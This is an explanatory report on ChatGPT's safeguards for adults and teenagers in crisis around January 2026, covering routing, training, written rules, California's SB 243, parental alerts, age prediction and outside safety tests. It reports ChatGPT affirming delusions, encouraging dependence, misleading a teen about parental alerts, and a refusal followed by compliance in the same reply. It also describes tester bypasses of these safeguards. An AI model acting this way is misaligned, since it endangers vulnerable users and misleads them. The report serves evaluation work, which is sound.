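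800,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 71,200 deaths a year

That is almost 1,400 a week. Altman had made a similar estimate in his September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. According to Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, Altman started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, which gave 1,500. Roytburg describes those 1,500 as people who may have spoken to ChatGPT about suicide and then died anyway. The estimate doesn't support that description, since many of them may have used ChatGPT without ever mentioning how they felt. Altman concluded from the estimate that "We probably didn't save their lives," which was less defensive than the conclusion he would draw in January.

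The estimate of 71,200 deaths shows only that the number is in the tens of thousands, because it wrongly treats ChatGPT's users as a typical sample of humanity. Regional suicide rates in 2021 ranged from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). Those rates would give 32,000 and 92,000 deaths. Age also matters, because suicide is very rare among young children, few of whom use ChatGPT. Lonely or ill people may also be more likely to talk to a chatbot, in which case more deaths would be expected among users even if ChatGPT did them no harm.

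The suicide rate is uncertain. WHO relies on statistical models for 97 countries that account for about 61 percent of the world's suicides, because their death records are not good enough. It also warns that officials often record suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

### What the comparison can and cannot prove

Lawsuits and press reports known by January 2026 included at least eight suicides, all in 2025. That is about one for every 9,000 suicides expected among ChatGPT's users in a year anyway. With so many expected deaths, some people would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before they died even if it had always responded perfectly, so a list like the one Musk shared proves little on its own.

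But the small fraction doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. The count of eight includes only suicides in which someone found the conversations, or already knew of them, and made the connection public. Sophie Rottenberg's parents took five months to find her conversations, and other families may never look.

The total could also hide a real effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1 percent, about 700 more or fewer people would die each year. That change would be far too small to notice in an estimate that could be wrong by tens of thousands. Even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it contributed to, it could still have contributed to Adam Raine's.

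To find out whether ChatGPT changes the suicide rate, researchers would have to compare people who are alike except for their exposure to it. Comparing users with non-users is not enough, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already in trouble. Researchers could match the two groups by age, country and psychiatric history, but they would probably still miss some of the reasons people confide in ChatGPT.

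Random assignment would solve that problem. OpenAI could hardly assign people to a version it believed to be dangerous, but it could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen group first and compare that group with those still waiting. Even then, suicides are so rare that the groups would have to be enormous. A group of a million people would be expected to have about 89 suicides a year, and two such groups could easily differ by 10 or 20 by chance. The safeguard would have to change the suicide rate by roughly 30 percent, perhaps more, for a one-year trial of that size to detect the effect reliably.

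Suicide attempts would be a more practical measure. WHO suggests that there may be more than 20 for every adult who dies by suicide, so the same trial could detect a much smaller effect. OpenAI would need to learn about the attempts from users or from medical records, with the users' consent, because it often can't tell from a conversation what happens afterward. The company's October 2025 post and its two 2026 updates report improvements in ChatGPT's answers but contain no such comparison of what happened to users.

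## How was ChatGPT meant to protect an adult in distress?

By January 20, 2026, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to answer distressed adults with sympathy, withhold dangerous instructions and point them toward human help. The company had also built software around the model that could switch a conversation to a safer model or block a bad answer. Some of the training began in early 2023, but OpenAI had introduced many of the safeguards only in the previous six months.

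In October 2025, OpenAI published a sample conversation in which a user, after many earlier messages, writes that a vessel hovered above his house and that planes and jets are targeting him. "They are stealing my thoughts, inserting new ones I don't want," he writes, and he begs for help. He doesn't mention suicide or threaten anyone, so some of the safeguards below would not apply to him.

| Safeguard for adults | Date | Status on January 20, 2026 |
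|---|---|---|
| Training to withhold self-harm instructions and show empathy | Early 2023 | Deployed |
| Referral to crisis lines | In place by August 2025, with more local lines by December | Deployed |
| Classifiers that block replies | In place by August 2025 | Deployed |
| Human review of threats to others | In place by August 2025 | Deployed |
| Reminders to take a break | August 4, 2025 | Deployed |
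| Safe completions | August 2025, with GPT-5 | Deployed |
| Routing of sensitive conversations | Announced September 2, in testing by September 28, 2025 | Deployed, but the receiving model is uncertain |
| Retraining of the default model on distress | October 3, 2025 | Deployed and carried into GPT-5.2 |
| Written rules on delusions | Made explicit October 27, 2025 | Published as a goal that the models did not fully meet |
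| Message to a contact the user has chosen | Under consideration in August 2025 | Opt-in idea, not launched |

Adults did not have to turn on any of the deployed safeguards. That is a strength, since few people in a crisis will look through a settings menu.

### Which model answered

ChatGPT's current model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It came in an Instant variant, which answers quickly, and a Thinking variant, which reasons at length before answering. People on the free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, got Instant unless they chose Thinking. Other subscribers could let ChatGPT switch between the two.

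Paying subscribers could also choose GPT-4o until OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Someone who had grown attached to GPT-4o could keep talking to it long after OpenAI had retrained the default model. OpenAI responded to this problem with routing, which passes a conversation from the model in use to another judged better suited to it.

On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The company argued that models which reason before answering apply safety rules more consistently and are harder to trick.

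By September 28, OpenAI was testing the system, and users of GPT-4o had noticed. Nick Turley (2025), the head of ChatGPT, responded to their "strong reactions" by saying that the system routed one message at a time and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, so a user who didn't ask might not know a different model had answered.

On October 3, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or a model that doesn't reason before replying. OpenAI had retrained Instant to handle distress and judged it as good as GPT-5 Thinking in such conversations. Instant also replies faster, which is useful in a crisis. A month earlier, the company had justified routing by the benefits of extra reasoning, but now it was relying on Instant's new training.

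With the December release, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to Thinking when a question seemed to need more thought. That change was about difficult questions, not safety, and the release notes do not name the model that received sensitive messages afterward. It was most likely GPT-5.2 Instant, the successor to the model OpenAI chose in October. If so, routing mainly affected subscribers who had picked an older model, because most free users already had GPT-5.2 Instant.

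Routing also depends on detecting the distress. OpenAI described a router that considers the conversation's context, so it could in principle catch a message that looks harmless by itself, which the classifier that scored Adam Raine's last photograph at zero apparently could not do. But because each switch covers only one message, a subscriber could get a careful answer from the safer model and then return to GPT-4o as soon as he sent a message that did not trigger the router.

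### What OpenAI trained the model to do

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, says the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. The model should instead acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. GPT-4o had this training too, so if the Raine complaint quotes its answers to Adam accurately, they show an existing safeguard failing.

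With GPT-5, OpenAI added a training method called "safe completions". It trains the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, which may mean giving a general answer without the dangerous detail. The older approach mainly trained the model to decide whether to accept a request, and a user could influence that decision by giving an innocent reason, as Adam Raine did. Focusing training on the content of the answer should make the model harder to fool this way. It could help a novelist write about a character's despair while withholding the details it would withhold from anyone else.

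Neither kind of training does much for the man who fears the aircraft, because he isn't asking for anything dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in the same August post, using the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The company promised an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a user back to reality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates an update for people in distress to October 3.

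For that update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that it calls "taxonomies". Each describes what one kind of sensitive conversation looks like and which responses are good or bad. The mental health guide covers psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. Another covers suicide and self-harm, and a third covers emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI defines a type of harm, measures how often it occurs, and then asks outside experts to review its definitions. Next it retrains the model or changes the product, and measures again. It uses the guides both to teach the model and to grade it. If a guide were wrong about what helps a delusional person, the model could learn the mistake and still get a high grade, so it matters who checks the guides.

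OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from its network of nearly 300 clinicians. Some wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, while others analyzed its answers, rated their safety or gave general advice. Each did at least one of these tasks, but they did not necessarily all approve the guides or the finished model. The psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from new and older models.

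These experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. That is clearly better than the 50 percent expected if they had labeled answers by tossing a coin, but they still disagreed about roughly one answer in four. In those cases no answer would have satisfied all the experts, so OpenAI had to decide which view to train into the model.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2, the new default model, as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It reports that GPT-5.2 scored better than GPT-5.1 in tests on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

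### The written rules

OpenAI also publishes rules for its models' behavior, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 27 version tells the model to look for signs of delusion or mania and not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress.

One of OpenAI's examples is a user who thinks that television newscasters can read his thoughts. If he seems calm, the model may say that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences and ask whether the newscasters ever say things that don't match his thoughts. If he adds that this is starting to stress him, OpenAI marks down the same reply because it ignores his distress. The model should then decline to explain why anyone would target him, suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, and tell him where to call if he feels unsafe.

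In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland, where he hopes to "connect the final dots". The model should recommend rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and should not search for flights. This is a large intervention, because buying a plane ticket is legal and the model's judgment of the user's state of mind is only a guess.

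If a user says he might kill himself, OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge what he feels, encourage him to contact someone he trusts, give him crisis numbers, and "never change or quit the conversation". The model must not tell him to think positively or only refer him to a therapist and a hotline.

OpenAI thus kept the instruction that the Raine family's lawyers had criticized. The instruction avoids leaving someone alone in a crisis, but it makes their safety depend on every later answer, even in a long conversation, where the safeguards are weaker.

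Some of the rules are also harder to override than others. The requirement to respect users' real-world relationships has "root" authority, the highest level, so no user or outside developer can override it. ChatGPT may be warm to someone who confesses romantic feelings for it, but it may not claim a special bond or encourage him to withdraw from his friends. The general guidance on mental health conversations has only "user" authority, so a user can explicitly override it. He could presumably tell ChatGPT to stop suggesting therapy, but not to help him cut himself off from other people. From December 19, users could also change ChatGPT's settings to make it warmer and more enthusiastic, but under these rules this should not weaken the ban on exclusive attachment.

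The version of the Model Spec in force on January 20 dated from December 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes that revision as an addition for teenagers and says the existing principles still apply to adults. ChatGPT may not always have followed these rules, as OpenAI states in the October version that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

### The answer to the man who feared the aircraft

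OpenAI's sample reply shows how the company wanted the retrained model to respond. The reply first thanks the user for saying how he feels and recognizes that he is scared. It then tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It also acknowledges that what he sees in the sky may still seem unexplained, so it contradicts his belief without denying that he saw something.

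The reply then offers a calming exercise in which he names five things he can see, four he can touch and three he can hear, then breathes slowly and puts his feet firmly on the floor. It explains that under stress people can find patterns that make them feel watched. It suggests contacting a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, and mentions the American crisis line. It ends by asking which part of the experience frightens him most.

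This reply is far better than the answers that confirmed Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions. It also comes after many messages, when OpenAI's safeguards had been least reliable. Still, at more than 350 words, it is long for a man in a panic to read. ChatGPT also says "Let's keep talking" soon after urging him to talk to someone else. That follows from the rule against quitting the conversation, but it gives him a reason to stay with ChatGPT when the aim is to get him to a person. Because OpenAI chose the example, it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of ChatGPT's typical behavior.

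### Crisis lines, blocked replies and breaks

If the man had written about suicide, the model should also have referred him to a crisis service. In August 2025, OpenAI listed the 988 hotline for the United States, Samaritans for the United Kingdom and the directory findahelpline.com for other countries. By December 18, OpenAI was showing local helplines through a partnership with ThroughLine. The model was originally trained to make the referral, so the referral depended on the model detecting the danger, and the user still had to make the call.

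The next safeguard checks ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's classifiers look for replies that violate the model's safety training, and the system blocks the ones they catch. The blocks are stricter for minors and for people who have not logged in, so a logged-in adult gets the most permissive version. For all users, OpenAI blocks image outputs that depict self-harm.

This safeguard does not depend on the model's judgment, so it can work when the training has failed. But OpenAI conceded in August that some replies that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more dangerous replies but also blocks more harmless ones, perhaps including a sympathetic answer to someone who needs it.

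Reminders to take a break depend on session length, not on what the user writes. They began on August 4, 2025. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". One click on "Keep chatting" dismisses it. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before a reminder appeared, although its later post refers to "very long sessions".

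Long sessions can weaken the safeguards and can also become too long for the model to process in full. According to the *Model Spec*, the system then drops part of the conversation, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material. A user might not know that ChatGPT no longer has access to something he wrote earlier. If he stops when reminded to take a break, he may therefore also avoid using ChatGPT when it is least reliable, but he is free to continue.

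### When employees read a conversation

Under OpenAI's stated policy, a small team of human reviewers would see the man's conversation only if the system detected that he was planning to hurt someone else. The reviewers can ban the user, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

This policy might not have flagged Soelberg, because the conversations public by January contained no plan to attack his mother. A reviewer who knew the whole history might still have worried, but a system that screens for planned violence would not necessarily have sent his conversations to a reviewer.

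OpenAI did not report self-harm to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. If this policy was already in force when Joshua Enneking told ChatGPT his plans, the referral to the authorities that the chatbot had allegedly described to him did not exist.

There are good reasons not to call the police automatically. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed possible suicidal planning or intent, so reporting even one in ten would mean 120,000 reports a week, many of them about people in no immediate danger. People might also stop confiding in ChatGPT, and a police visit can itself be dangerous. During a crisis, officers shot one of the men whose deaths the press linked to ChatGPT.

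Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* noted, however, that a human therapist would have had to report that Sophie Rottenberg was a danger to herself. Privacy is also a weaker objection to contacting a friend whom the user has named in advance. OpenAI was considering an opt-in feature for this in August 2025, but its release notes through January 20, 2026, don't list one.

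### What the law required

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, had been in force for less than three weeks when Altman wrote his post. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, according to Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*.

The California Legislature's statute *Companion chatbots* (2025) allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must also disclose that it is an AI. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

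Lawyers disagreed about whether the law applied to ChatGPT. It covers an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, concluded that this probably includes most general-purpose chatbots, because the test is what a system can do, not its purpose. Perkins Coie, another law firm, read the law more narrowly, as covering chatbots "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* considered the scope uncertain for general-purpose products. OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position.

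The broader reading fits the text better. The definition uses the word "capable", not "designed", and the exemption for business and productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use. ChatGPT can remember users between conversations, it played a therapist for Rottenberg over several months, and OpenAI measures how attached people become to it. The best evidence for the narrower reading is an analysis written for the California Legislature, which contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. That suggests lawmakers were mainly worried about other products, but they did not write the distinction into the definition. The definition therefore probably covered ChatGPT, although no court had had time to decide.

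Even so, for adults, the law required little that OpenAI did not already say it was doing. It doesn't specify how often a protocol must work or require a company to alert a relative or the police. It also doesn't address delusions, so its rule on crisis referrals would not have helped the man who feared the aircraft unless he also mentioned suicide or self-harm. New York had enacted its own law in May 2025, which ZwillGen describes as requiring companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and detect expressions of suicide and self-harm.

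Starting July 1, 2027, California's law will require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The office must publish the figures. If the law covers ChatGPT, the first report should include the referrals ChatGPT made in January 2026.

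## What extra protections did teenagers have?

On January 20, 2026, ChatGPT limited violent and sexual material for teenagers who had given their real age. Parents who had linked their account to their child's could also receive an alert if the child seemed at risk of self-harm. OpenAI had just begun rolling out its system for finding teenagers who had signed up as adults, so most of those teenagers probably had no extra protection when Altman wrote his post.

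### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept it. The teenager can end the link, but the parent receives a notice.

Parents with a linked account can set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. They can turn off voice mode, image generation and memory, and can keep the teenager's conversations out of the training data for future models. With memory off, however, ChatGPT may lose track of a warning sign that the teenager mentioned the week before.

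Parents can't normally read their teenager's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company may alert them in rare cases of possible serious self-harm. Software first looks for signs that a teenager is thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company promised to share only what a parent needs to protect the child. It expected to send some false alarms but preferred that to staying silent.

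OpenAI's reviewers did not do this for adults at risk of self-harm. In September 2025, OpenAI was also working out when to call emergency services for a teenager if it could not reach a parent.

If no parent had linked an account, nobody received an alert, however clearly the teenager described a crisis. By January, teenagers without a linked parent still got the filter for sensitive content if they had given their age. OpenAI's announcements about teenagers don't give the number of families who have linked accounts. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, argued from experience with social media that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

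Common Sense Media (2025) tested the controls within a month of their launch. It called them meaningful progress but rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. Alerts about suicide and self-harm arrived, but often more than 24 hours late. Human review may explain some of the delay, though Common Sense Media did not establish the cause. This is the test closest in date to Altman's post, and it suggests that a parent in January could not count on an alert arriving in time.

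### Age prediction

Parental controls do little for a 14-year-old who claims to be an adult and never mentions ChatGPT at home. OpenAI built age prediction to identify such users. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age among the signals. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation.

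If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to five kinds of content:

- graphic violence or gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behavior
- sexual, romantic or violent role-play
- depictions of self-harm
- extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting and body shaming

These limits change what the teenager sees, but they don't alert anyone. Even when the system correctly identifies a teenager, alerts require a linked parent.

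OpenAI said it would choose the safer experience when it was unsure of someone's age. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. By late 2026, Persona could also ask for a government ID in some countries. According to the help page, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

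OpenAI launched age prediction on the day of Musk's warning, but not in response to him, since it had been planning the feature since at least September 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that users received notices about under-18 protections in November. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the launch to OpenAI's plans to allow adult content.

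The rollout could not have protected many more teenagers by the time Altman posted. Bloomberg published Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026) early that afternoon, New York time, when the rollout was just starting. Users in the European Union had to wait several more weeks because of regional requirements. OpenAI told Axios that the system could still take up to two weeks to make a prediction in October 2026 (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026).

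### How often did it get ages wrong?

OpenAI published no error rate with the launch. The only figure came from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

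About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would misclassify 12 million of them. Fewer than that probably went without protection, because teenagers who gave their real age should have received the filter anyway. It is unclear when OpenAI measured the rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says only that the system made this many errors "at times".

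The system also mistakenly put some adults in the teen version after the rollout, and they objected to proving their age, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. No rate is available for these errors, but if ChatGPT had 800 million adult users, a 1 percent rate would put 8 million of them in the teen version.

The safer default helps only when the system flags its age estimate as uncertain, so a child confidently misclassified as an adult gets the adult version.

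### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles, which deal with teenagers, to its written rules, the Model Spec, in December 2025, so they were in force when Altman posted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) summarized the company's approach to teenagers as four commitments: to prioritize their safety, steer them toward help from people in their lives, treat them as teenagers, not adults, and be open about how its systems should behave.

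The company also made the principles stricter that month. ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language with minors, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings within the ordinary app. OpenAI turns it on for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom age prediction places under 18. The launch added alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and several tools meant to stop students from copying answers. Many of the other protections, including quiet hours and alerts about self-harm, dated from 2025.

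The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on October 7. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch (July 13 to August 17) and the rest between August 25 and September 28. They used accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds, plus a few registered to 19-year-olds. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

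OpenAI replied that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the parental controls became active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That objection applies to the parental alerts, but most of the prompts tested ChatGPT's answers, which did not depend on a parent's account. ABC News also noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. The Institute discloses industry funding in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says it controls its own findings.

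### Alerts that did not arrive

Alerts about self-harm already existed in January, and the Institute tested them in two ways. First, it created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent before the first message. The testers played a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who harmed herself, or one of two older girls with eating disorders, and they were explicit from the first few messages. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

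The other test lasted weeks and did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from a 13-year-old's linked account, and psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. Two alerts came, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. Two alerts came again, each within the hour.

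The low ratio emphasized in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) is a poor measure of the system, because a parent doesn't need 251 emails about the same child. The three-day delay and the hour of explicit conversation without any alert are much worse. The alerts also didn't show when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the testers continued to write about the same subjects.

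OpenAI said that linking accounts can take several hours because it has to confirm the parent's identity, and that it had committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The Institute found that it had linked some of the accounts that sent no alerts less than three hours before the test, but others earlier. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that "several" accounts had passed the activation period and still sent no alerts (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's explanation therefore covers only some of the failures.

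The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but the accounts that produced no alerts were also new, free and recently linked, while those that produced alerts were paid and had been in use for weeks. A better test would have the "teenager" disclose a crisis for the first time on an account that had been linked for months and used only for homework.

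In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT also told the supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were turned on. A teenager who believed this might speak more openly, but would have reason to feel deceived if an alert then went out.

### Other protections that existed in January

Quiet hours worked until a tester got around the parent's schedule by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could probably fix this by using the time zone in the parent's settings.

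The age-prediction test exposed a more serious weakness, as none of the test accounts moved to the teen version. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its replies. Adam Raine's family similarly complains that ChatGPT had stored his age but did not treat him differently.

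OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately requires several signals rather than accepting a stated age alone. This is partly reasonable, since an adult may be joking or writing dialogue for a character. The seven-day test was also shorter than the two weeks the system may need, so it doesn't prove that the system would never have identified these accounts. But a teenager can have many conversations in two weeks. OpenAI said that users get some weaker protections during the wait, but the Institute's testers saw no change in the safeguards.

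Limits on role-play, also in place by January, had mixed results. ChatGPT refused every romantic or explicitly sexual role-play testers proposed, both before and after the August launch. But it sometimes said it would not act out a violent scene, then acted it out in the next sentence. It also played the role of a partner when a tester asked whether it was cheating on her.

### What ChatGPT told teenagers in a crisis

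The Institute also tested ChatGPT's answers to teenagers in trouble. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and testers sent them from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
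| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's claim that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" referrals comes from the 74 percent figure. The drop from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The share of answers that named a hotline fell further, mostly because of a few topics. It dropped from 63 percent to 3 percent for depression and from 88 percent to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm.

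The Institute did not count advice to tell a trusted adult as a resource, and that advice became more common. For many 13-year-olds, a parent in the next room may be more useful than a phone number. But turning to a parent would not help the suicidal character in the alert test, whose father was abusive, so a good answer often needs to include both the advice and a phone number.

OpenAI responded that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Fried reports no figures, and if OpenAI was counting total displays, the increase could just mean that more teenagers were using ChatGPT or writing about a crisis. The Institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause the differences.

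The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound and sometimes better than before. ChatGPT generally withheld self-harm methods and plans for restrictive eating. After the launch, its answers were about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade level. Before the launch, nearly all its answers to the crisis prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13 percent did afterward.

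The results from before the launch are the better guide to January because they don't involve the August features. But they date from six months after Altman's post, so they don't measure what a teenager would have seen that day.

### Failures in the newer features

Several of the reported failures concern features that did not exist in January. OpenAI announced the alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not turn them on until September 10, so parents may have relied on them for more than three weeks before they were active.

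With Study Hours, parents can choose when new chats start in a tutoring mode that offers hints instead of answers. Testers left this mode by deleting "@study" from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried it had made Study Hours flexible on purpose. Being able to leave the mode so easily is a failure that matters for homework, but it has little to do with the vulnerable users Altman was writing about.

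Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, which suggests that the reminders depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a teenager spends in the app. Adults had already been receiving break reminders since August 2025 when OpenAI promised them as part of a healthier experience for teenagers.

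The stricter rules on friendship changed little. When a tester said that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. It also agreed to talk all night when asked, though it mentioned the importance of sleep. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. A year earlier, in OpenAI's announcement of parental controls, Torney had called the controls "a good starting point".

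## What could ChatGPT not yet do for an adult in crisis?

In January 2026, a parent who linked their account to a child's might receive an alert, but ChatGPT could not contact anyone on behalf of a suicidal adult. Its safeguards tended to weaken in long conversations, and a warning sign in one conversation might not affect its responses in the next. OpenAI had acknowledged all three problems by late August 2025 but did not announce its main remedies until May 2026. In January, paying subscribers could also still choose GPT-4o, the model blamed in many of the lawsuits.

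### Long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it might give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

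In this example, ChatGPT detects the danger at the start, but its answers still get worse. Counting referrals is therefore a poor way to judge a long conversation. OpenAI's main evidence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, but that is compatible with the breakdown the company had described. A safety test that ends after a few messages would also miss the problem.

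OpenAI didn't explain the cause. ChatGPT's model doesn't change during a conversation, but it bases each answer on the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If it has agreed with a user's theory for several hundred messages, it may well continue to agree. The safety training has to outweigh all of that text, and it may do so less reliably if most of the training examples were short. This explanation is plausible but not established.

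Allan Brooks, one of the survivors who sued in November 2025, had no history of mental illness but fell into paranoia for about three weeks during such a conversation, according to Fortune (2025). Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had not been reinforcing his beliefs during those weeks, helped him get out of it.

Crisis referrals may not help much when a user loses touch with reality gradually. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found a common pattern in which people start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects. The chatbot then keeps validating what they say. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published by The Observer, points out that helplines are meant for acute moments of crisis. Someone whose decline is gradual may never have a moment that triggers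 a referral.

Break reminders were one of the few safeguards that responded to how long a conversation had lasted, and OpenAI was slow to introduce them. The idea came from a study of heavy users that appeared online in March 2025, according to a New York Times report on the MIT Media Lab's website. OpenAI's safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the suggestion aside until months later, after it had heard how severely some users were affected.

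By January, OpenAI had retrained the default model and estimated that it was more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations. But the company was still working on the problem five weeks after Altman's post, when it announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health to help it find risks and improve ChatGPT's answers.

### Separate conversations

Starting a new conversation removes the accumulated text, which may help if ChatGPT has been reinforcing a delusion, but it can also remove warning signs. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to die, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks for help with a farewell letter. Without Monday's message, the request could come from someone who is changing jobs.

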